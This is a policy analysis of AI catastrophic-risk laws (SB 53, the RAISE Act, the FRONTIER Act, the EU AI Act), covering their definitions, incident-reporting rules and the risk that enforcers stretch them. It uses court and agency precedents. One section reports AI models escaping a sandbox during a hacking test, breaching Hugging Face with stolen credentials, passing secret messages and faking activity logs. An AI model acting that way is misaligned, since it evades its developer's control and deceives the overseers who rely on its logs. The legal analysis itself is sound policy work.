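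| Events reportable before anyone is hurt | Some deception of the developer by a model | The same deception; theft of a model or tampering with it; any loss of control | The same deception; theft of a model or malicious tampering with it | Some, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
| Source | California Legislature; New York State Senate | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan | Anthropic | Articles 3 and 55 of the Act |

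### The European Union's open-ended definition

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects. A risk qualifies if it comes from the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the European market because of the models' reach or because of harm to any of the interests in the table. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't list causes. An official could classify an election deepfake, a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that makes teenagers lonely as a harm to "society as a whole", which is one of those interests.

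The three tests for mission creep are of little use here, because almost any aim falls within the law's purpose. The breadth is deliberate. The European Parliament wanted the law to protect fundamental rights, and an open definition can cover dangers that nobody listed. But it leaves companies and courts with few grounds for objecting that an inquiry has gone beyond the law's purpose.

The EU then tried to add a list through its Code of Practice, a voluntary document developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The first draft, in November 2024, named six kinds of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry, and discrimination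 had moved to a list of risks companies could choose to consider.

Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. They argued that the draft made protection of fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and that the drafters of a code had no right to rewrite a law in this way. Civil society groups made similar objections. Some companies thought even the shorter list went too far. Meta refused to sign the final Code, which it said went beyond the Act.

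The final Code, of July 2025, is a compromise. Developers must always assess four specified risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers draw these from broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and "societal well-being", with harm to democratic processes as one example. The four specified risks are therefore a minimum, and listing them doesn't stop the Commission from asking why a company overlooked another risk.

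A broad definition also makes compliance more expensive. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) will often require developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk, and harm to society is far harder to rule out than help with a nuclear weapon.

### How courts have treated stretched definitions

American courts have often refused to use a broad definition to apply a law far outside its purpose. They have done so on different legal grounds, though, some of which would not help a company facing a state attorney general.

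The closest parallel to AI catastrophe laws is *Bond v. United States* (2014). After Carol Anne Bond learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant, she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend once burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law defined a chemical weapon as almost any toxic chemical that a person has for a purpose the treaty does not allow.

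All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly shown it meant to turn a local assault into a federal weapons crime, and that nobody would ordinarily call what she did chemical warfare. The other three thought the words of the statute plainly covered her, but ruled for her on constitutional grounds.

So a third of the court would have read the definition just as the prosecutors did. The chemical-weapons law had no minimum scale, whereas SB 53 requires 50 casualties. A drafter shouldn't expect judges to add a minimum later. The majority relied heavily on the division of power between Washington and the states, an argument that would give a company no defence against California's attorney general. The decision also came seven years after Bond's arrest.

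*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work, and prosecutors charged him under the statute. The Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. It held that the phrase covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who use open parts for a bad reason. The majority warned that, on the government's reading, an employee who checked the news on a work computer might be a criminal.

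"Evading control" in SB 53 raises the same problem. It could mean getting past a barrier or disobeying any instruction. Under the second reading, each developer's instructions would determine what the law covers, much as employers' computer policies would have determined what the anti-hacking statute covered. A legislature could define loss of control as a model's getting past a technical restriction or continuing to act after its developer has tried to stop it. This definition would leave out a model that gained influence by persuading its developer's staff. Some researchers consider that a serious danger, and a drafter who agrees could add it as a separate item.

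In two cases from 2004, private companies rather than officials tried to stretch the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans products that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. They used the same technique of reading a definition literally and ignoring its purpose. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a maker of garage-door openers sued a rival whose universal remote could open its doors, arguing that the remote bypassed a lock on the opener's software. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, rejected this argument because homeowners were only opening their own garages, which had no reasonable connection with copyright infringement.

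In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a printer company sued the maker of a chip that let cheaper toner cartridges work in its printers. Lexmark won an order against the chip in early 2003, which stood until the Sixth Circuit overturned it in late 2004. The court found that Lexmark's lock did not really control access to the printer's software, because anyone who owned the printer could read the program from its memory. The judges compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front. SB 53's exclusion for public information follows the same logic, since restricting what a model tells people about a poison does little good if a library book explains it equally well.

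Courts do not always require a connection with the law's purpose. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit declined to follow *Chamberlain* because it found no such requirement in the statute's words. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's very broad definition of "air pollutant." A legislature that wants enforcers to show a connection with catastrophic risk should write that into the law. One sentence would be enough, such as "The Attorney General may bring an action under this chapter only to prevent or reduce a catastrophic risk." The drawback is an extra argument in every case, which a company could use to delay even an ordinary suit over a missing document.

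### Five incidents under SB 53

A good way to test a definition is to apply it to events that officials would be under pressure to act on. Of the five events below, four are invented and one happened in July 2026.

**A suicide after conversations with a chatbot** is not a catastrophic risk. The threshold is more than 50 deaths, and encouraging a suicide is not among the listed crimes, since California treats it as an offence separate from murder. Fifty-one such deaths in a year would still not qualify, because they would not be a single incident. The law could cover such a death only through the looser rule on reporting a loss of control that causes a death, and a definition based on barriers would largely prevent that.

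Suppose a campaign worker uses a frontier model to make a deepfake video of a candidate confessing to a crime, and the candidate loses the election. Nobody has died and no property is damaged, so SB 53 does not apply. If the video sets off riots in which 60 people die, the case meets the casualty threshold, but SB 53 still excludes it because making a video at a person's request is not on its list of causes. The exclusion matters because a governor might want to stop deepfakes of politicians. The EU's definition would probably cover both versions.

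OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test. They got in with stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack itself.

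A later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents, meaning copies of the models working on their own, left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and the losses were far below $1 billion, so there was no catastrophe. OpenAI had to report the incident only if it met the rule on models that deceive their developers. That rule excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior" and requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

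KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), who examine the law's conditions one at a time in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less sure. They note that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, because "this behavior" in the law refers to deceiving the developer, and a hacking test isn't designed to elicit that. They thought deception was arguable and that the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. They wrote in July, before the news of the faked logs, which are much better evidence of deception than anything public then.

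The state took the narrow view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The investigators had not yet published their findings. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation. The case for a duty to report now looks fairly strong on deception but uncertain on catastrophic risk, because SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase in that risk.

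If a model gives a wrong answer at a public demonstration and its developer's shares lose $2 billion in value, the loss is twice SB 53's threshold, but the law excludes lost share value. The exclusion was one of several late changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes to an effort to meet opponents' concerns. It covers only equity, not a similar fall in the price of bonds or a cryptocurrency, and the law counts intangible property as property. A bad demonstration would still fall outside the law's list of causes, but a crash that began with a cyberattack might not. It would be safer to exclude "loss of market value of any financial asset".

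If a criminal gang used a frontier model to write ransomware that locked a hospital's computers, and patients died, SB 53 probably wouldn't cover the attack, even with 60 deaths. Most people would expect a law on AI catastrophes to cover that many deaths. But the weapons on SB 53's list are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a cyberattack counts only if no human is meaningfully in charge. Here the gang is in charge. If it instead released an agent and left it to choose its own targets, the attack could qualify. A ransomware attack could also reach the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, cost its parent company more than $2 billion, although much of that was lost business and emergency spending that may not count as damage to property.

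The hospital case shows that a tight definition can exclude harm the legislature wanted to prevent. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking among its concerns, but the definition leaves out hacking that people direct. An attorney general who stretched the law to cover the gang's attack would be pursuing the legislature's aim but going beyond the law's wording. The FRONTIER Act's "cyber weapon" would cover this case, but it would add a vague new term. A narrower alternative would be to cover expert-level help with an attack on hospitals, power, water or other essential services, still subject to the same threshold of deaths or damage.

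### Early warning and the opening it gives officials

A developer can have a duty to report an incident long before there is a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a single death from loss of control is enough to trigger that duty, and the rule on deception requires no injury. The original bill went further, but amendments limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For example, a developer now has to report the theft of a frontier model to the state only if it results in death or bodily injury.

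If a rule requires the danger to be clear before anyone reports it, the report will come too late to give much warning. Arnold and Llerena argue that the public will usually know about a mass-casualty event without a report, and that officials need reports to find out whether a strange event is dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

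The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm and that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. The bill would therefore have covered the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. It would probably also have covered an incident OpenAI disclosed a day earlier, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

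But the bill doesn't define loss of control either, so it is unclear whether a developer has lost control when a coding agent keeps working for a minute after an engineer tells it to stop. A company that runs thousands of agents might see this several times a week. If each unreported case is a possible violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day, an official could usually find one and offer to overlook it in exchange for a concession on some other subject. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns of a more ordinary problem, which is that confusing incident reporting with other kinds of information sharing can produce rules too broad to act on.

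The wider triggers still seem worth having. The July escapes were the kind of warning these laws are meant to collect, and the public learned of them largely because the companies chose to disclose them. Legislatures can limit officials' discretion without narrowing the triggers. SB 53 protects a developer that makes a misleading statement in good faith, but not one that reasonably decides an event isn't reportable. A legislature could add that protection for companies that record their reasons at the time. Some companies would abuse it, but the written record would give investigators something to examine. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first, with a fuller report later or on request, which would also make doubtful cases less work to report.

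Another approach is to describe the conduct more exactly. The amendment to SB 53 that OpenAI proposed targets conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information, as Engadget reported. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without covering every disobedient agent. The proposal was late, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure eighteen days before. The wording also fits the Hugging Face attack a little too closely. It would not cover an agent that shut down a power station without reading any files, because no confidential information would have been exposed. Adding "or disrupt the third party's operations" would cover that case.

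### Who may change the definition

In California only the legislature can change the definitions. Each year from January 2027, the Department of Technology must send it recommendations on how to define "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply to themselves before they start training. The legislature's findings also say that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed" if so. An official who wanted to cover those companies without a new law would have to explain why none was needed.

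The Department's yearly task does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. That protects them from drift, but it also means that no agency has to tell the legislature about gaps such as the hospital case. New York's arrangement is better because its new office can recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual report, starting in 2028, but cannot make them itself. The office can also add reporting requirements if they serve the law's purpose, which gives it some influence over what companies disclose.

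Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce could raise the coverage thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. This is odd, because the official must also consider advances in software and hardware efficiency. Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less computation, which is a reason to lower thresholds.

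A power that can only shrink a law's coverage can still allow favouritism, even if it seems safe from mission creep. An under secretary could exempt a favoured company from the heavier duties by raising a spending threshold to just above what that company spends, while its larger rivals remain bound. The bill requires public notice and comment, a link to catastrophic risk and a 180-day delay, so the favour would at least be visible.

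The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's computing threshold. Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review each year which developers are covered. Anthropic also expects the list of risks to change over time, but its proposal doesn't settle who would change it. The right computing threshold is a technical question that may need a new answer every year, so an official could adjust it within limits that the legislature sets. But adding a new kind of harm to the list changes the purpose of the law, and the legislature should make that decision itself.

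## Choosing the enforcer and limiting its discretion

A tight definition limits which cases an enforcer can win, but it does much less to limit which cases the enforcer opens, delays, settles or drops. An official can therefore still trade threats of enforcement for concessions. The temptation to do so depends partly on the official's other responsibilities. Someone who also supervises banks has more to threaten a company with, and more to offer it, than someone who only reads safety reports.

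### Five possible enforcers

The table compares four enforcers that legislatures have chosen or proposed with a new agency that would do nothing else.

| Enforcer | Expertise | Other missions | Political exposure | What it could trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected attorney general (California) | Many litigators, few AI specialists | Consumer protection, antitrust, crime | Voters; hopes of higher office | Consumer and antitrust cases |
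| Office inside a financial regulator (New York) | Cybersecurity; examining confidential risk controls | Banks and insurers | Governor, who appoints the superintendent | Treatment of a developer's banks and insurers |
| Commerce Department (FRONTIER Act) | Testing AI models; controlling sensitive technology | Promoting US business; export controls | President, who can dismiss its leaders | Export licences |
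| European Commission | A dedicated AI Office | Competition, online platforms, trade | Member governments; foreign trade pressure | Competition and platform cases |
| New single-purpose agency | Can hire for the job, but starts from nothing | None | Depends on who appoints its leaders | Only its own cases |

California's attorney general has a large staff of lawyers and doesn't answer to the governor. Voters can remove an attorney general who abuses the job, but the job can also lead to higher office, as it did for Jerry Brown, who became governor, and Kamala Harris, who became a US senator. An ambitious attorney general will get more attention from a suit about teenagers and chatbots than from one about a missing paragraph in a safety framework. SB 53 also routes incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so the attorney general depends on another office to notice problems.

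The Commerce Department probably has the most relevant expertise in the United States, but it also has the most to offer or withhold in a bargain with AI companies. A company that wants to sell abroad may care more about an export decision than about any fine. The department also has a duty to promote American business, which creates the kind of conflict that Carrigan blames for poor performance at agencies with many programmes. Emil Michael, the White House official who threatened further export controls on uncooperative companies, has also claimed that the executive branch has a wide range of other tools, according to the Cato Institute.

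The European Commission works under tighter procedures. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, so it could use an AI case to win concessions in a dispute over tariffs. The Act's purpose is so broad that outsiders would struggle to show this had happened.

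A single-purpose agency could bargain only with its own cases. But an agency whose successes are invisible has a reason to look for other work, and this one would deal constantly with a few companies that might later want to hire its staff. A new agency seems out of proportion to a state law with penalties of $1 million to $3 million, and limiting an existing office makes more sense. The case for a new agency is much stronger if a federal law lets officials stop a model, because the FRONTIER Act would otherwise give that power to the department that controls exports.

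### What New York's office can do

The RAISE Act's new office reports to the superintendent of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

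The office's broadest power is to write regulations "as needed" to implement the act. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains that the office must first give notice and take comments. Any reporting requirements it adds, such as follow-up information after an incident, must serve the act's purpose. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, yet the final version leaves many specifics to the office. The purpose requirement is a useful but weak limit. It should rule out a regulation making companies report how their chatbots answer political questions, but a company might have to sue to establish that.

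The department charges large frontier developers for the full cost of administering the act, in "pro rata" shares. The act sets no cap and doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the work cost $6 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million a year, as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. These fees spare the office yearly budget fights, which gives it less reason to seek publicity. They also make it easier for the office to grow, although it can bill companies only for administering this act. The legislature should write the formula into the law so that no official can adjust a company's bill as a favour or a punishment.

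A large frontier developer must pay its share and keep a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must name the company's contacts and main owners and contain "all the information required by the office". A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

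The act doesn't let the office refuse a statement on safety grounds, so this is not quite a licence. But the office designs the form, so it could treat a disfavoured company's answers as incomplete. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement and collect any unpaid fees. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts a missing disclosure statement among the violations that the attorney general can also penalise, which would raise the possible penalty to $1 million.

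The ban on operating without a statement could matter more than either penalty. Under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. A dispute over a defective statement could therefore, at least in theory, lead to a court order against a model. The legislature could prevent this by making the monetary penalties the only consequence of a defective statement.

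The attorney general enforces the rest of the act, and can seek penalties from a large frontier developer for four kinds of violation:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to follow its own safety framework

The act gives the office no power to sue over these violations, issue subpoenas or stop a model. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, including incident reporting, but the act sets no penalty for breaking them. Davis Polk points out that the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk has this gap.

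### NRA v. Vullo

The Supreme Court has already heard a claim by the National Rifle Association (NRA) that Maria Vullo, this department's superintendent under Governor Andrew Cuomo, used insurance enforcement to punish the gun-rights group for its politics. Judge Denny Chin set out the NRA's version of events in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025).

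The investigation began legitimately in September 2017, when Manhattan prosecutors told the department that Carry Guard, an insurance programme the NRA endorsed, appeared to be illegal. The programme covered gun owners who injured or killed someone, even if they did so intentionally and went beyond reasonable self-defence. The department investigated Lockton, which administered the programme, and later the insurers Chubb and Lloyd's of London. Within weeks it found that the coverage probably broke state law and that the NRA had been promoting insurance without a licence.

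In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The NRA alleged that Vullo then met senior executives at Lloyd's and told them she wanted to use her powers to weaken the NRA. She allegedly went through technical violations in their market and made clear that Lloyd's could avoid liability for some of them by helping her. Lloyd's agreed to cut back its business with the NRA. According to the Supreme Court's ruling, as quoted in The Washington Times (2024), the department would in exchange pursue only the Lloyd's syndicates that served the NRA and "ignore other syndicates writing similar policies".

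In April, Cuomo announced that he had directed the department to urge companies to consider how doing business with the NRA could harm their reputations. Vullo sent banks and insurers letters with the same message. Lockton and Chubb signed consent orders with the department in May, and Lloyd's did so in December. All three admitted that some of the insurance was illegal, agreed to pay penalties and accepted substantial limits on future business with the NRA.

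The NRA sued in May 2018. A federal trial judge let its First Amendment claims against Vullo continue, but in 2022 the Second Circuit ruled that she had been doing her job. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on May 30, 2024. According to the summary on SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Court held that the NRA had plausibly alleged that Vullo violated the First Amendment by coercing companies she regulated in order to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy. Under the Court's test, a plaintiff must show conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech.

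Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion left Vullo free to criticise the NRA and to pursue the insurance violations. The NRA conceded that the policies were illegal, but their illegality did not excuse a threat aimed at its advocacy. Bloomberg Law's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court's Narrow NRA Ruling* (2024) described the decision as a relief for regulators, who kept wide latitude.

The court decided only that the case could go on. As The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains, the court assumed the allegations were true, and the NRA would have had to support them with evidence at trial.

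In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit again ruled for Vullo on the ground of qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless the law was already clear when they acted. Earlier cases dealt with pressure on speakers or on businesses that carried their speech, such as a book distributor and a billboard company. Insurers don't carry anyone's speech, and no case before 2024 had clearly established that pressuring them could violate the NRA's rights. The judges added that they had got the question wrong in 2022, so they could hardly expect Vullo to have known the answer in 2018.

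The Supreme Court refused to hear the NRA's appeal on February 23, 2026. It gave no explanation, and no justice noted a dissent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*. The lawsuit had lasted nearly eight years and ended without any finding about what Vullo did.

A future superintendent probably couldn't use the same defence, since the 2024 decision made the law much clearer. If an official threatened an AI developer's insurers because of the developer's politics, the facts would be close to those of Vullo's case. A genuine violation by the developer, such as a late incident report, would not excuse the threat.

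The case also shows a risk created by where New York put its AI office. AI developers need insurance and loans, and the superintendent regulates many of the companies that provide them. An official with a grievance against a developer could pressure its insurer without opening a case under the RAISE Act. The legislature could forbid the superintendent from raising a developer's RAISE Act matters with banks and insurers, except to warn them of a danger to their own systems.

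This doesn't mean that the department habitually abuses its powers, or that financial regulators are worse than other enforcers. The superintendent also has less direct leverage under the RAISE Act than Vullo had over insurers, whom she could investigate, settle with and refer for criminal prosecution. The ruling protects only speech, so the First Amendment probably wouldn't help a company if an official offered to overlook a late report in exchange for a new office in Buffalo.

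### Merger approvals at the Federal Communications Commission

Officials can win concessions without ordering anything if a company needs their approval. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, decides whether mergers that transfer its licences serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". In 2025 it approved three mergers after the companies made promises about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.

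The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to block mergers by companies that promoted "invidious forms of DEI discrimination" and opened an investigation into the policies of Verizon, which was trying to buy the broadband company Frontier Communications, according to TheWrap's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon-Frontier Communications Merger*. In March, T-Mobile told the FCC that it was ending some of its DEI goals and programmes, and the agency approved its purchase of the fibre company Lumos a day later, according to OPB's *Verizon ends DEI policies to get FCC's blessing for its $20 billion* (2025).

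On May 15 Verizon wrote to Carr that it was closing its DEI team and would stop setting diversity goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Verizon Wins FCC Nod for Frontier Deal After Ditching DEI*. FCC staff approved Verizon's merger with Frontier the next day without a commission vote. Commissioner Anna Gomez, a Democrat, called it a "backroom deal", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $20 Billion Verizon–Frontier Merger* (2025).

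The promises in the third merger extended to journalism. In July the FCC let Skydance buy Paramount, which owns the CBS network, for $8 billion. Skydance promised not to create any DEI programmes at the new company, to offer a range of political viewpoints, and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to evaluate complaints of bias. In a footnote to *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), the FCC kept open a complaint that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris, but observed that CBS and Skydance had already done both things the complainant wanted.

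Paramount had also settled a lawsuit that President Trump brought against it and CBS News. The FCC called the suit unrelated to its review. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, accused the agency of using its power to pressure Paramount into settling.

Carr justified the promises by saying they would keep the merged companies' practices "consistent with the law and the public interest". In the FCC's (2025) announcement of the Paramount decision, he added that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that Skydance's commitments could begin to earn that trust back. The FCC's *Frontier Communications Parent, Inc. and Verizon Communications, Inc. Application for Consent* (2025) cites decisions going back to at least 1998 for the agency's power to attach conditions to a merger, and it treats companies' voluntary commitments as a proper part of the review.

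Whether this was mission creep depends on how far "the public interest" extends, and Carr can argue that it includes preventing discrimination. But FCC staff found no material harm from the Verizon merger, so the company's promises were not needed to remedy any. This suggests that the FCC used its power over the merger for another purpose. Verizon might have dropped its programmes anyway, since OPB notes that many companies with no business before the FCC were doing the same, but the timing makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation.

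Verizon offered the changes itself, so the FCC never had to prove that Verizon's programmes were illegal. A company that has just won approval has no reason to appeal, so a court is unlikely to examine the deal. An AI law that required approval before a model's release would let the agency obtain concessions in the same way. The law could limit this by listing the grounds for refusal and setting a deadline for the decision, though an understaffed agency might then miss a real danger.

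### Overlapping cases against AI companies

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints include allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users.

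These suits are legitimate and don't depend on a catastrophic-risk law, but they create a problem when the official bringing a consumer case also has a safety case against the same company. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face incident, and New York's will be able to sue under the RAISE Act from January 2027. An attorney general with both kinds of case can settle them together, and outsiders then can't tell what the company conceded in one case to get better terms in the other. If Biber is right, the safety case is more likely to suffer, because its results are harder to see.

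The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, has also begun looking into AI safety. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The Cato Institute cites reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and says the agency also intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

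The theory behind this is presumably that a company deceives its customers if it sells a slanted chatbot as a neutral one. That is reasonable in a narrow case, such as when a company advertises a chatbot as having no political slant but secretly instructs it to favour one party. But people disagree about what counts as bias, so an official could allege it against almost any chatbot.

The FTC can pursue both a developer's security failures and its chatbot's political answers under the same ban on unfair or deceptive practices. An official could therefore drop questions about a security failure in return for changes to the chatbot's political answers, and present the result as an ordinary consumer settlement. There is no public evidence that the FTC has offered such a deal. Only Congress could prohibit one by statute, because state laws can't limit what a federal agency does.

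District attorneys can probably enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which would create a further overlap, but no court has decided the question. Section 17205 of the Business and Professions Code adds the Unfair Competition Law's remedies to those in other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and SB 53 doesn't. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the standards of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the federal law directly.

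A developer's best reply would be to cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), where the same court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to bring a case the legislature has barred. But after *Rose*, a court would probably want a more explicit bar than SB 53 contains.

If the borrowing works, any of California's 58 district attorneys could seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, which a trial judge had calculated by counting misleading communications about its pelvic mesh products. A misleading safety statement on a popular website might produce a similar count. Private plaintiffs would be a smaller threat, because the Unfair Competition Law requires them to have lost money or property and doesn't let them recover damages.

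California's legislature could fix this by following the state's consumer privacy law, which prevents people from using its provisions as the basis for a private suit under another law. SB 53 could bar everyone except the attorney general from using its provisions this way, so that only the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. New York needs the fix less, because the attorney general who enforces the RAISE Act also holds the power to sue under section 63(12).

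### Limits on the enforcer's discretion

Giving one official the exclusive right to enforce a law protects companies from competing demands, but the law may go unenforced if that official is timid, busy or friendly with the company. A legislature can reduce this risk by requiring the attorney general to answer in writing, within a fixed time, whenever the office that receives safety reports refers a case.

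New York's act rules out private lawsuits based on its provisions. Such suits can expose an enforcer who does nothing, but excluding them still seems right for laws like these because private plaintiffs have their own reasons to stretch a definition, as the garage-door and printer companies did with copyright law.

A closed list of violations, like the RAISE Act's four, stops an official from suing a company for general irresponsibility. The list's weak point is the duty of a company to follow its own framework. A company that makes forty detailed promises can break more of them than one that makes five vague ones, so strict enforcement punishes candour. The penalty should depend on how much a broken promise increased catastrophic risk. New York already ties penalties to the "severity" of the violation, which allows this.

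Equal-treatment rules address the sort of deal the NRA alleged, in which the department would pursue one group of insurers and ignore others selling similar policies. The NRA also claimed selective enforcement, but the trial judge dismissed that claim because Vullo had absolute immunity. A statute could avoid arguments about motive by requiring the attorney general, before suing, to list similar violations from the past three years and explain any difference in treatment. Because there are so few frontier developers, the list would be short and sometimes empty.

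Published enforcement criteria would make those explanations easier to check. Useful criteria would include the size of the danger, whether the company hid it, and whether it had done the same thing before. The enforcer shouldn't promise to ignore minor violations, because companies would plan around that.

Assigning separate staff to safety cases would help prevent gradual drift, such as a consumer lawyer borrowing a safety file because it is convenient. It would do little to stop an attorney general who supervises both teams from combining their cases. It would also keep some of the few government lawyers who understand frontier models away from the consumer team, which needs them too.

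A ban on unrelated settlement terms is the most direct way to stop an enforcer from trading away a threat of enforcement for unrelated concessions. One sentence in the law could achieve most of this: "A settlement may require only a penalty under this section, correction of the violation, and measures to prevent its recurrence." Article 93 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar but looser limit. It lets the Commission make a company's commitments binding if they are measures to address a systemic risk, which is a broad term.

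The US Justice Department has tried a narrower limit as internal policy. In 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions restricted settlements that sent money to outside groups. The Biden administration lifted the restriction in 2022, and Attorney General Pam Bondi restored it in 2025. The limit should be in the statute because an internal policy that each new attorney general can remove offers little protection.

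Even a statutory ban is hard to enforce because the official and the company both want the deal. The law should require them to publish the whole settlement and have a judge approve it. When officials close a case without a settlement, both sides should have to sign a statement that the company promised nothing in return. The ban would exclude some worthwhile terms, such as money for independent safety research, but that loss is worth accepting because the power to direct such money would also let officials send it to their friends.

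### One settlement, term by term

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer in New York reports a critical safety incident nine days after confirming it, when the limit is 72 hours. It has also released a model without the outside test it promised in its framework. The attorney general is already suing the company on consumer-protection claims over its chatbot's conversations with teenagers. The two sides draft a settlement covering all three matters.

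| Draft term | Result under a ban on unrelated terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million penalty | Stays, subject to the other limits | The act provides for it |
| An outside test now, and two years of checks on incident reporting | Stays | Corrects one violation and helps prevent the other |
| $15 million for affected families | Moves to the consumer suit | Concerns a different law |
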